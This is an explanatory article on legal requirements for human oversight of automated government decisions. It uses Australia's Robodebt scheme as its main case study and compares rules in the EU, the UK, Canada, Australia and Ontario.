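# Human oversight requirements for automated decisions in government: when they apply, what they demand and how they relate to transparency

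## Government decisions, automation and the human check

Government departments decide who receives a pension, who may enter the country, which families a social worker visits and which tax returns an auditor examines. Officials once made these decisions from paper files. Most now use software, and in some programmes no official looks at the case. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that an official uses to make one. Human oversight means that a person monitors such a system and has the power to correct, override or stop it. Many governments require this oversight by law, usually for only some uses of software, and often together with a duty to tell people that software played a part in their case.

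The software can be very simple. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives the example of a program that uses an "if A, then B" rule to check whether pensioners qualify for a grant to help with electricity bills. Engineers reserve the term "artificial intelligence" for programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data, but Sales treats both kinds of program as automated decision-making. There is good reason to do so, because the most costly failure described below came from a division calculation.

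### One application, from form to letter

Suppose a woman loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit on a government website. She enters her last wages, her rent and her bank details. A program fetches her tax record and compares it with the figures she entered. Another program scores the application for risk of error or fraud. A caseworker then opens the file and sees the rules for the applicant's age and household, a provisional figure for her income, and a recommendation to pay, refuse or ask for more documents. The caseworker clicks, and a letter goes out. In a fully automated version, there is no caseworker, and the program that calculated the income figure also issues the letter.

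Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* gives a similar list. Software can help to find the facts, guide an official through the law and policy, recommend a decision, make an interim assessment, or make the final decision. The early steps matter more than they seem to. If the program has the wrong income figure, every calculation based on it will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct, and a caseworker who sees only the result is unlikely to notice.

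A person can check an automated decision before it takes effect, while the system is running, or afterwards. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it, as when a caseworker must click before a letter goes out. With a human on the loop, the system acts alone while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a program might pay and refuse claims by itself while a supervisor watches the refusals and can halt the run or reopen a file. In other cases, the only person involved may be a reviewer who sees the file weeks later, if the applicant complains.

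None of these positions guarantees that anybody thinks about the case. A caseworker with a long queue may click "approve" on every recommendation without opening the documents. Approving a system's output without independent consideration is called rubber-stamping. Automation bias is a different failing, the tendency to favour an automated output when other information contradicts it, and researchers have measured it in experiments. It can affect even a conscientious caseworker, who reads the file, finds a payslip that contradicts the program's income figure, and still uses the program's figure. If she trusts the payslip instead and departs from the recommendation, her decision is an override. Lawyers call human involvement meaningful when a person considers the case and can change the result.

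### The public-law reasons for a human decision-maker

Public law, the body of rules by which courts control government, developed around individual officials. Statutes tend to give a power to the holder of a named office, in phrases such as "the Secretary may" or "the Minister must be satisfied". English judges kept particular officials within the limits of their powers and expected them to account for their actions. Sales recounts that the judges never developed a concept of the state as a single legal actor. If a program produces a refusal that no official has considered, a court may ask whether the person Parliament chose has made a decision at all. A legislature can remove this objection fairly easily by enacting that the program's output counts as the official's decision.

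Discretion is harder to remove through drafting. Where a statute says that an official "may" do something, she must consider the case in front of her and stay open to an exception, even when her department has a sensible general policy. A simple program allows only the exceptions its designers foresaw. Sales warns against rigid, mechanical decisions, and also against officials simplifying a policy beforehand so that a machine can run it. His example is *Johnson*, a 2020 case about Universal Credit, the British benefit for people on low incomes. The rules counted whatever pay arrived within a monthly assessment period, so a claimant whose payday moved because of a weekend could receive two salaries in one period and lose much of her benefit. The government argued that an automated calculation covering millions of people needed simple inputs, but the Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational.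 However, the rigidity in *Johnson* was in the regulations themselves, so a caseworker would have had to apply it too. The argument from discretion does not apply where the law leaves no choice, as with the electricity grant.

An official who is about to decide against someone must generally hear her side first, and must often give her reasons afterwards. Sales cites *Osborne v Parole Board*, in which Lord Reed tied the right to be heard to dignity, because people regard themselves as responsible agents and should have the opportunity to take part in decisions about them. A hearing is worthwhile only if somebody can understand what she says and change the outcome. Officials who cannot tell how their software reached a result also cannot explain it to her, or to a judge if she sues.

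Sales acknowledges that human decision-makers have faults too. No caseworker can check a decision for consistency against all the past ones, and officials sometimes act on whim without realising it. In *Bridges*, a challenge to live facial recognition by the South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal objected that the rules left too much to individual officers, who could choose whom to look for and where. The argument for a human check supports review by a person who works within rules and has the facts of the file to hand.

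### Robodebt: a check removed

The best-documented example of a government removing that person is Australia's Robodebt. This is the popular name for a welfare debt programme that ran under several official titles from early 2015 to late 2019, according to its agency, Services Australia. Catherine Holmes led a royal commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, which reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces her overview of the scheme.

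The Department of Human Services had for years compared the earnings that benefit recipients declared with the earnings that their employers reported to the tax office. Glenn (2017), then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that this found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff could investigate only about 20,000 of them, so they took the ones with the highest risk. Before the department raised a debt, a compliance officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, require the employer to supply detailed pay information.

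In its 2015 budget the government adopted a plan to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. Processing them was to supply most of the 1.7 billion Australian dollars that ministers expected a larger package to save over five years. From September 2016 software ran most of the process. It sent each recipient a letter asking them to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it, or simply agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had stated, often the whole financial year. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit received, the software raised a debt.

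But Australian law set the benefit by what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose, using invented figures to keep the sums easy, that the full benefit for the applicant in the earlier example is $500 a fortnight. She may earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. She works for the first half of the year at $1,800 a fortnight and claims nothing, then loses her job and lives on the benefit for the second half. Her employer reports $23,400 for the year, an average of $900 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

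| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | Earned $1,800 each, no benefit | Earned $900 each |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | Earned nothing | Earned $900 each |
| Benefit due in each of those | $500 | $500 − ½ × ($900 − $150) = $125 |
| Benefit paid in each of those | $500 | $500 |
| Debt | $0 | 13 × $375 = $4,875 |

She declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software assigned half her wages to months when she had no wages. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring her bill to $5,362.50.

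Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Someone who earns $300 every second fortnight, stays on benefit all year and declares none of her earnings is overpaid by $75 on 13 occasions, or $975 in total. Spread evenly, her income is $150 a fortnight, exactly the permitted amount, so the calculation shows no overpayment. Glenn noted that some people came out ahead. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, and staff had earlier kept roughly to that limit, using it seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). According to the same summary, the department knew beforehand, from an internal analysis in 2014, that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the figure staff reached by hand.

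Averaging became so common because recipients now had to disprove a debt, whereas under the old process the department had to establish it. Some had to account for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and the department had stopped using its legal powers to get pay records from employers. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. From this Holmes inferred, in a passage reprinted by the campaign group Self Employed Australia in its *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that at full scale 60 per cent of the planned reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. By 27 January 2017, according to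 the overview in Tasmanian Times, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes Holmes's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in the calculation and notification of debts during the online phase. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that she called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". Before the scheme, a compliance officer would have asked our applicant's employer for dates, and the debt would have been dropped. The scheme removed the official whose job was to find out whether a debt existed and who had the power to drop it, and merely having staff involved did not replace that protection. For about a year before the software was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to some 100,000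 discrepancies, by Glenn's count. In January 2017, a Centrelink whistleblower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence already on file. The department publicly said the claims were incorrect, but it also introduced a manual check, which Holmes took as tacit confirmation of some of the staff's concerns.

The outside checks were slow. Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department, and ministers cited that finding for two years. Holmes's later account supersedes it, because the two departments involved had misled Glenn's office about the legal advice. Tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned, but the department corrected those cases and kept using averages in others. The government obtained the Solicitor-General's opinion only after two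 recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019, and the opinion went against it. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that averages alone would no longer support a debt. The second case, *Amato*, ended in a settlement with a court declaration that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

The government repaid $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts that the Commission put at $1.751 billion in total. Adding the two sums would probably count some money twice. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that argued for a royal commission, estimated $1.73 billion of illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and included the money already repaid in that figure.

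The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automation. The first was that the Commonwealth should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review for people affected, plain-language notices on departmental websites explaining the process, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. The second was that it should consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and usability. Neither recommendation would require an official to look at a case before the decision takes effect. The Australian Government accepted all the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle, and proposals for the framework followed in 2026.

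### Where to require a person

There is a practical reason for that reticence. At 20,000 files a year, the department would have needed more than forty years to review 866,857 discrepancies by hand. Many of those reviews would not have been worth doing, since staff had already taken the most promising files each year and, Holmes thought, had probably found most of the money. A rule that an official must consider every automated step would also apply to the electricity grant, where the only question is whether the applicant is a pensioner, and would delay an answer that nobody doubts. But removing officials entirely does not always produce savings. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to hire large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

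So legislators apply the duty to provide oversight, or to disclose the use of software, only when certain conditions, usually called triggers, are met. A trigger may depend on how much of the decision the software makes, how much harm a mistake would do, a list of uses such as benefits or policing, or circumstances that ministers specify later. Each choice leaves some cases out. For example, a duty confined to decisions that software makes alone would have covered Robodebt's online phase from September 2016, but arguably not the year before, when officials were raising debts by the same method themselves.

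## When a decision counts as automated

A rule for decisions that software makes alone needs a test for "alone", because staff see many files before a letter goes out. In a hypothetical benefits office, a program compares each application with tax and bank records and gives it a fraud score from 0 to 100. It recommends refusal for any score above 80. An officer sees the score, the recommendation and a link to the documents, and she has full legal power to disagree. She signs 60 files an hour, which leaves a minute for each claimant, and her name appears on the refusal letters.

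Whether she or the program made that decision depends on where she works. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, it depends on how much she contributed. Under Canadian federal policy, it depends on the software's contribution. In Australia, the main question is whether Parliament has authorised a computer to make the decision.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using software to evaluate a person or predict something about her from her data, as the fraud score does. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, breaks the article into three conditions: there must be a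 decision about an individual, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 covers a government agency's decision depends mainly on whether automated processing alone produced it.

An agency may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. Governments mostly rely on an authorising law. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to give her own view and to contest the result. An authorising law must contain "suitable measures" to protect her, but the article does not require human intervention to be one of them. A legislature that wants to automate benefit refusals therefore has some room to choose other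 protections. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive categories.

In joint guidelines finalised in February 2018, Europe's data-protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exempt an agency from Article 22 whenever a person clicked a button. They said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and that a decision is still automated if an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the outcome. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI, London's technology office for local councils, and the law firm Shoosmiths, similarly advises that review in Britain must be "more than a token gesture".

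By that standard the decision probably still counts as automated despite the officer's signature, because a minute is too short to check a score against three months of bank statements. But guidelines do not bind courts, and the agency that employs the officer is the first to judge whether her review is genuine.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast the article as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the decision instead. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would still be open to argument whether a person's signature is enough to take a decision outside the article. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decide whether to adopt the changes.

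### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

A German lender refused credit to a person, called OQ in the court papers, because of a poor score from the credit-reference agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score but received only a general description. OQ then complained to the data-protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took no action against SCHUFA. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court.

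SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the lender made the decision. If that were right, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender could point to an employee who had approved the refusal, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but could say that it had not made the decision.

The CJEU closed that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of practice, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU also settled an argument about whether the "right not to be subject" to such decisions applies only once a person objects. It read the phrase as a prohibition in principle, which, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is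 making the (automated) decisions?*, nobody has to invoke.

Government agencies also share scores. A tax authority might calculate a fraud score for a benefits agency, and if the agency follows it almost every time, the tax authority may itself be making automated decisions and need a law that permits them. What the officer does in her minute of review would then matter less than how strongly the agency relies on the score. It is less clear what SCHUFA adds when one agency both calculates the score and issues the decision, because the claimant then has a single body to ask and the guidelines on token involvement already cover the case.

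Reliance is also hard to prove. Suppose that 42 of the officer's 420 daily files score above 80, and that she refuses 41 of them. She might simply be following the score, or she might be checking each file carefully and finding that the score is accurate. Files in which the documents contradict the score would help show which it is, but an agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 has little reason to count them.

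### "No meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR when it left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that copy with four new articles, whose main provisions have applied since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. This weighs against finding the benefits officer's involvement meaningful, since the fraud score is nearly all she looks at.

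The definition is close to what regulators already took "solely" to mean, but the consequences have changed more. The lawyer Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British agency may now fully automate most significant decisions if it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For these, the agency generally needs either explicit consent, or legal authority together with a substantial public interest. Disability and sickness benefits depend on such data, so much welfare work remains under the stricter rule.

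Parliament left "meaningful" undefined, as the law firm Kennedys points out in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Ministers may make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement, and both Houses must approve them. A minister could declare that reviewing a file a minute is not meaningful involvement. She could also declare that an officer's signature is enough whenever the documents are open on the officer's screen, in which case people whose cases were reviewed that way would lose the safeguards. Until ministers use this power, interpretation is left to the courts and the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK had left the EU.

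For the police and other law-enforcement bodies, Parliament used the same test but limited it to decisions with adverse effects. It also allowed these bodies to withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about this later check.

Much less human involvement is enough to take an intelligence service's decision outside the rule. Such a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The benefits officer has 420 such opportunities a day, so under this wording her agency's decisions would fall outside the rule even if she never used them.

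### Canada: software that assists judgment

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies when a system assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought in a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision, however carefully she reviews the case, and even systems that only supply her with information. The guide's examples include estimating the probability of fraud, scoring a client, and recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit. The department's obligations vary with the system's impact level, which is graded from I to IV.

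This broad scope includes tools that may never harm anyone, such as programs that summarise a client's file for an officer, chatbots that suggest a course of action to staff, and software that sorts applications by complexity. The department must assess each system's impact and report publicly. Some large gaps remain. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays some benefits as well as collecting tax, because of the agency's founding statute. It also excludes national security systems, and systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly modified since.

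The drafters also had to separate judgment from calculation, so they excluded programs that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. This exemption suits the electricity grant for pensioners. Robodebt is harder to classify. The better view is that it falls outside the exemption, because the software replaced a compliance officer's judgment about whether a debt existed and no statute prescribed the averaging. Still, a department assessing its own system might argue in good faith that dividing an annual income by 26 is a calculation.

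### Australia: permission for a computer to decide

Australian statutes give powers to named officials, so the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs "express legislative authority" to make an administrative decision itself. By 2024, federal statutes contained 46 provisions giving that authority. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, says Parliament added these provisions one at a time, with insufficient safeguards and, in many cases, none.

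Parliament went furthest in permitting automation in 2026, when it legislated for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which had 774,456 participants in March that year according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026). The bill received Royal Assent on 20 August (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Introduction into parliament*), and the automation part was due to start a week later. It lets the chief executive of the scheme's agency arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, which the law treats as the chief executive's own. The power extends to "evaluative determinations", which cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that somebody meets a requirement.

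The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out how this should work. The chief executive must first authorise the program in writing. For any evaluative determination, the chief executive must also publish a standard operating procedure that lists circumstances and fixes an outcome for each, such as always yes if circumstances A to D are present and always no if E to H are. The program must be able to establish each circumstance objectively, and a person must decide any case the procedure doesn't cover. For example, the agency might automatically approve cheap equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's existing plan.

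The agency must also publish a statement about each arrangement, and any notice that the law already requires must disclose that a program took the action. The chief executive may replace a result that she considers wrong, and the agency's annual report must include information about such replacements. The House of Representatives added a requirement to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Senate's later changes, which the department summarised in *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), did not deal with automation directly, but one gives participants 28 days to answer a debt notice before the agency announces whether it will recover the money.

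The government's best argument is the volume of claims, which the agency processes at a rate of more than 660,000 a day. At the benefits officer's pace of 420 a day, the agency would need almost 1,600 people who did nothing else, and each claim would still get only a minute. Ministers also argued that the bill listed only provisions the agency could automate with high confidence, mainly those on claims and payments, and that participants keep whatever rights of review they would have against a human decision.

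Brennan and colleagues replied that express authority to automate discretion was, to their knowledge, unprecedented in Australian law. They compared two hypothetical benefits. If the only condition is that the applicant appears on a database of citizens, a computer can check it as well as a person can. If the applicant must also be at risk of poverty, somebody has to weigh their circumstances, and fixed categories miss the unusual ones. They found nothing in the bill that required oversight by ordinary staff. The minister could add further provisions by legislative instrument, which either House of Parliament can disallow, but Parliament would have no such veto over the operating procedures. Because only the chief executive could replace a wrong result, they expected a backlog of requests, with no duty on the chief executive to consider every one.

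The two sides largely agree on easy approvals, but they seriously disagree about the list of circumstances in which the answer is always no. A participant who fits that list is refused even if she has a good reason that its author never thought of, and nobody hears the reason unless she seeks a review or complains. Sales warned against simplifying policy in advance for a machine in this way. Brennan and colleagues would allow automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person. Their rule might add less work for the agency than the volume argument suggests, because rejecting a claim that exceeds a plan's funding limit seems to need only arithmetic, not discretion. When New Zealand's Parliament passed a welfare bill in May 2026, the responsible minister made a similar promise in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), saying that automation would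 be for decisions that "do not require discretion".

Australia does not yet have common rules for these authorisations. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 the government made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and asked the Attorney-General to lead it. In August, Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) still listed the framework as yet to be developed. Parliament therefore granted its broadest authority to automate before settling the conditions that such an authority should meet.

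According to the government's memorandum, a program that only assists a decision-maker, by calculating a figure or recommending an outcome, generally needs no statutory authority. The benefits officer's agency could therefore buy the scoring software and keep her as the decision-maker without asking Parliament for authority. It also wouldn't need an operating procedure or a published statement.

People can do much of the work on a case and still have no power over the result. In Australian aged care, assessors collect the information and a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool sets the level of funding. iTnews reported that assessors could not override it, even when people asked for reassessment because their health was getting worse and were given less support. At the time of that report, the Senate had passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgment, but the lower house had not.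 The disability agency had described a similar instrument as "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. Brennan and colleagues answered that a human presence reduces automation "only if the human has real power over the outcome".

### What a signature is worth to the agency

The same fraud score gives different results as the human contribution grows.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, new safeguards | Canada, federal directive | Australia, authority to automate |
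|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, no officer | Applies | Apply | Applies | Needed |
| Officer signs a file a minute | Should apply if her review is token, but the agency can dispute it | Should apply, unless ministers define her review as meaningful | Applies | Agency can say the software only assists |
| Officer studies each file and often departs from the score | Does not apply | Do not apply | Applies | Not needed |

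In the EU and the UK, an agency gains most by adding an officer who quickly signs off decisions that no one reviewed before. LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that in British law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also something data-protection law can require. An agency can therefore use a cursory review to argue that it does not owe a thorough one. Both legal systems reject meaningless review in principle, but the agency is the first to judge whether its own officer's review is adequate, and a claimant is poorly placed to correct that judgment. If the agency classifies a benefit refusal as a human decision, it does not have to tell the claimant about an automated one, so she may never learn that there was a score to dispute. The agency still has other duties, including those under general data-protection rules, and the claimant keeps any right of appeal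 in the benefit statute.

Nominal review may cost as much in wages as proper review on request. Suppose an officer now spends a minute signing each of 420 decisions, which takes a seven-hour day, and never has to explain the software's score. The agency could instead tell the 42 refused claimants that software had decided, and offer each a proper 20-minute review. If half of them asked for one, the reviews would also take an officer seven hours, and 21 people who think the software was wrong would get a hearing from somebody who can change the result.

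The British reform somewhat weakens the incentive to pretend that a decision is not automated, because agencies now have more freedom to automate openly. The old prohibition still applies to decisions that use health data, so agencies still have a reason to add an official's signature to those. In Canada a department gains nothing by adding one, since the directive covers the fraud score either way. Whether the officer gets more than a minute per file depends on the duties that come with being covered.

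## Ontario's statute: an oversight duty that regulations switch on

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* covers artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so it covers a system that learns to score fraud risk even if the benefits officer signs the letter. The Act also contains a duty to have a person oversee these systems, but the duty applies only to the bodies and in the circumstances that cabinet names in a regulation. No such regulation had been found by early December 2026.

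Todd McCarthy, the minister responsible, introduced the Act in May 2024 as part of Bill 194, which also amended the province's privacy statute. The bill received Royal Assent on 25 November 2024, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024*. The law firm Dentons reports that the Act came into force on 29 January 2025. The government's consolidated text starts on that day and does not mark any of the AI provisions (sections 5 to 8) as awaiting commencement. These provisions therefore appear to be in force, but they do not yet impose any duties.

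### What sections 5 and 6 ask for

A hospital emergency department might use a program that reads each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and suggests an urgency level from 1 (see a doctor at once) to 5 (can safely wait for hours). A nurse then confirms or changes the level.

If section 5 applied, the hospital would have to give the public information about its use of the system and adopt an accountability framework, which might set out who is responsible for what. It would also have to manage risk as the regulations require, meet any other prescribed requirements, and avoid any use the regulations prohibit. These duties can begin before the hospital starts using the system, because the section also covers bodies that "intend to use" one.

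Section 6 is more relevant to the triage desk. A body it covers must disclose information about its use of the system and ensure that an individual "exercises oversight of the use of the artificial intelligence system". Read literally, the section requires the same individual to provide additional information about that use. This would suit a nurse who can tell patients why they are waiting better than a privacy officer, who can answer questions about the program but cannot examine patients.

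The oversight applies to the *use* of the system, which could mean each result or the operation as a whole. A nurse who assesses every patient before the level takes effect is a human in the loop. A manager who reads a monthly report on waiting times is at best on the loop, and may be too late to help any particular patient. Either arrangement could satisfy the words of section 6, and the Act leaves the choice to cabinet.

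### The three blanks

Section 7 lets cabinet (formally the Lieutenant Governor in Council) make the regulations that section 6 needs to have any practical effect. They must specify which bodies section 6 binds, in which circumstances, and what the overseeing individual must do.

A public sector entity has no duty under section 6 until cabinet prescribes it. The Act defines these entities broadly, to include the institutions covered by Ontario's provincial and municipal privacy statutes, along with school boards and children's aid societies, which handle child protection. The Legislative Assembly is exempt. In its *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, read the definition as also excluding police services, courts and tribunals. That reading may go too far for the police, because their boards are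 subject to the municipal privacy statute.

Cabinet has even more freedom over the circumstances, because the Act contains no criterion for choosing them, such as the harm an error could do, the rights at stake, or how much of the decision the software makes. A regulation could cover every AI system that affects a person's income or health, or only systems that issue final refusals with no human involvement. Cabinet can also prescribe different circumstances for sections 5 and 6. For example, it could require hospitals to publish information about all their AI systems but require a human overseer for only a few.

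The statute is least detailed on what oversight consists of. Section 7 lists five matters that a regulation may settle for disclosure, including content, timing and exemptions, and four for accountability frameworks. For oversight it has a single line, which allows regulations "governing the exercise of oversight". Cabinet could use it to require training, enough time per case and the authority to change a result, or only that someone be named on a form. If cabinet prescribed hospitals and triage but made no regulation about the exercise of oversight, the duty would arguably apply with the ordinary meaning of "oversight", and a hospital could plausibly claim to comply by appointing the manager who reads the monthly report.

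The Act's definition of AI leaves a further gap. It covers a machine-based system that "infers" its outputs from the input it receives, which fits software that has learned from past cases. It fits less well where a programmer has fixed every step, as with the pensioners' electricity grant or Robodebt's division of annual income by 26. Such programs arguably infer nothing, so an oversight regulation might not apply to them unless cabinet used its separate power to add other systems to the definition.

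The minister can also set technical standards for the use of AI himself, under section 8. He could perhaps use them to require a minimum accuracy for triage programs. For cyber security, he may also issue directives, which are quicker to make because Ontario's general rules on regulations do not apply to them. The AI sections do not let him issue directives, so an oversight rule has to go through the ordinary process for regulations.

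### A duty with few consequences

Suppose cabinet has made the necessary regulations and the hospital ignores them. A patient waits five hours because the program rated her as a level 4 and nobody checked the rating. Section 12 prevents her from arguing that the Act itself gave the hospital a private-law duty of care towards her, which she would need to establish to sue for negligence. It does not remove any duty the hospital already owed her as a patient. Her case would rest on ordinary medical negligence, as it would have before 2024.

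Section 13 matters more for benefits and licences. It provides that failure to comply with the Act or its regulations "does not affect the validity" of any decision. If an agency refuses a benefit without the oversight that a regulation requires, that failure does not invalidate the refusal. The claimant should still be able to rely on the agency's general public-law duties to hear her side and, in many cases, to give reasons, because section 13 covers only breaches of the Act and its regulations. But she would have to show that the procedure was unfair, and the lack of required oversight would not be enough by itself.

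Section 13 protects decisions against every breach, including a complete failure to provide the person whose oversight the Act is supposed to guarantee. Some protection is reasonable. If a regulation required an agency to post a notice by a certain date, it would be absurd if missing the date by a day undid 10,000 correct payments. But the legislature could have dealt with that problem by protecting decisions only against minor breaches.

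Under section 14, if the Act conflicts with any other Act or regulation, the other one prevails. A welfare statute or another ministry's regulation that authorised software to refuse claims by itself would therefore override an incompatible oversight duty. The Act also has no fines, inspectors or complaints procedure, so an agency that ignored section 6 would mostly risk embarrassment if the breach were discovered.

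### Two regulations, neither on AI

On 23 March 2026 the government filed the first two regulations under the Act, one on cyber security and one on children's data. Both took effect on 1 July. On 25 March the law firm Hicks Morley noted in *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) that no regulation had dealt with AI.

The regulations on cyber security and children's data show how precise cabinet can be when it uses its powers under the Act. The Government of Ontario's web page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* explains that the cyber security regulation covers hospitals in three named grades, the University of Ottawa Heart Institute, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies. Each must assess its defences every two years and report a critical incident within 72 hours of confirming it. The children's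 data regulation requires school boards to give notice when they share a student's personal digital information with an outside software provider. They must notify a parent if the student is under 16, and the student if he or she is 16 or 17. Cabinet chose not to regulate children's aid societies in the same way, although the Act would have allowed it.

The government was still at an earlier stage on AI in the summer. The Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* promised further consultation "as we consider potential requirements for the broader public sector". The OECD's policy database entry *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), dated 9 September, described benefits that would follow "if regulations are approved".

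Ontario then published an AI strategy on 30 November. According to CityNews' *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres* (2026), the strategy aims for more than 115,000 AI-related jobs by 2031, and the accompanying rules cover data centres and their electricity. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that favours Canadian technological independence, found in its assessment *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026) that the strategy includes frameworks meant to build public trust, some of which are still to come, but no commitment to legislate on AI.

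Like Ontario's statute, Manitoba's requires human oversight only in circumstances prescribed by regulation. It received Royal Assent on 1 June 2026, as Mondaq's *Manitoba's New AI And Cybersecurity Governance Act* explains. Mondaq's *Manitoba's New AI And Cybersecurity Governance Framework For The Public Sector* adds that the Act is not yet in force and that it gives decisions made in breach of it the same protection as Ontario's does.

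### What ministries must do meanwhile

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* has bound all ministries and provincial agencies since 1 December 2024. It is an internal instruction from Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers, and does not depend on the Act.

A ministry that wants to use AI must first write down the problem it is trying to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It must identify and grade the risks, apply controls in proportion to them, and keep monitoring. Each year it must report its uses of AI to the ministry in charge of the directive, and it must help publish a list of them. If AI is involved in a decision that directly affects a member of the public, such as whether she is eligible for a benefit, the ministry must disclose this and give her a way to ask about it. She gains no new right to have the decision reviewed.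 Agencies have similar duties but their own approval processes.

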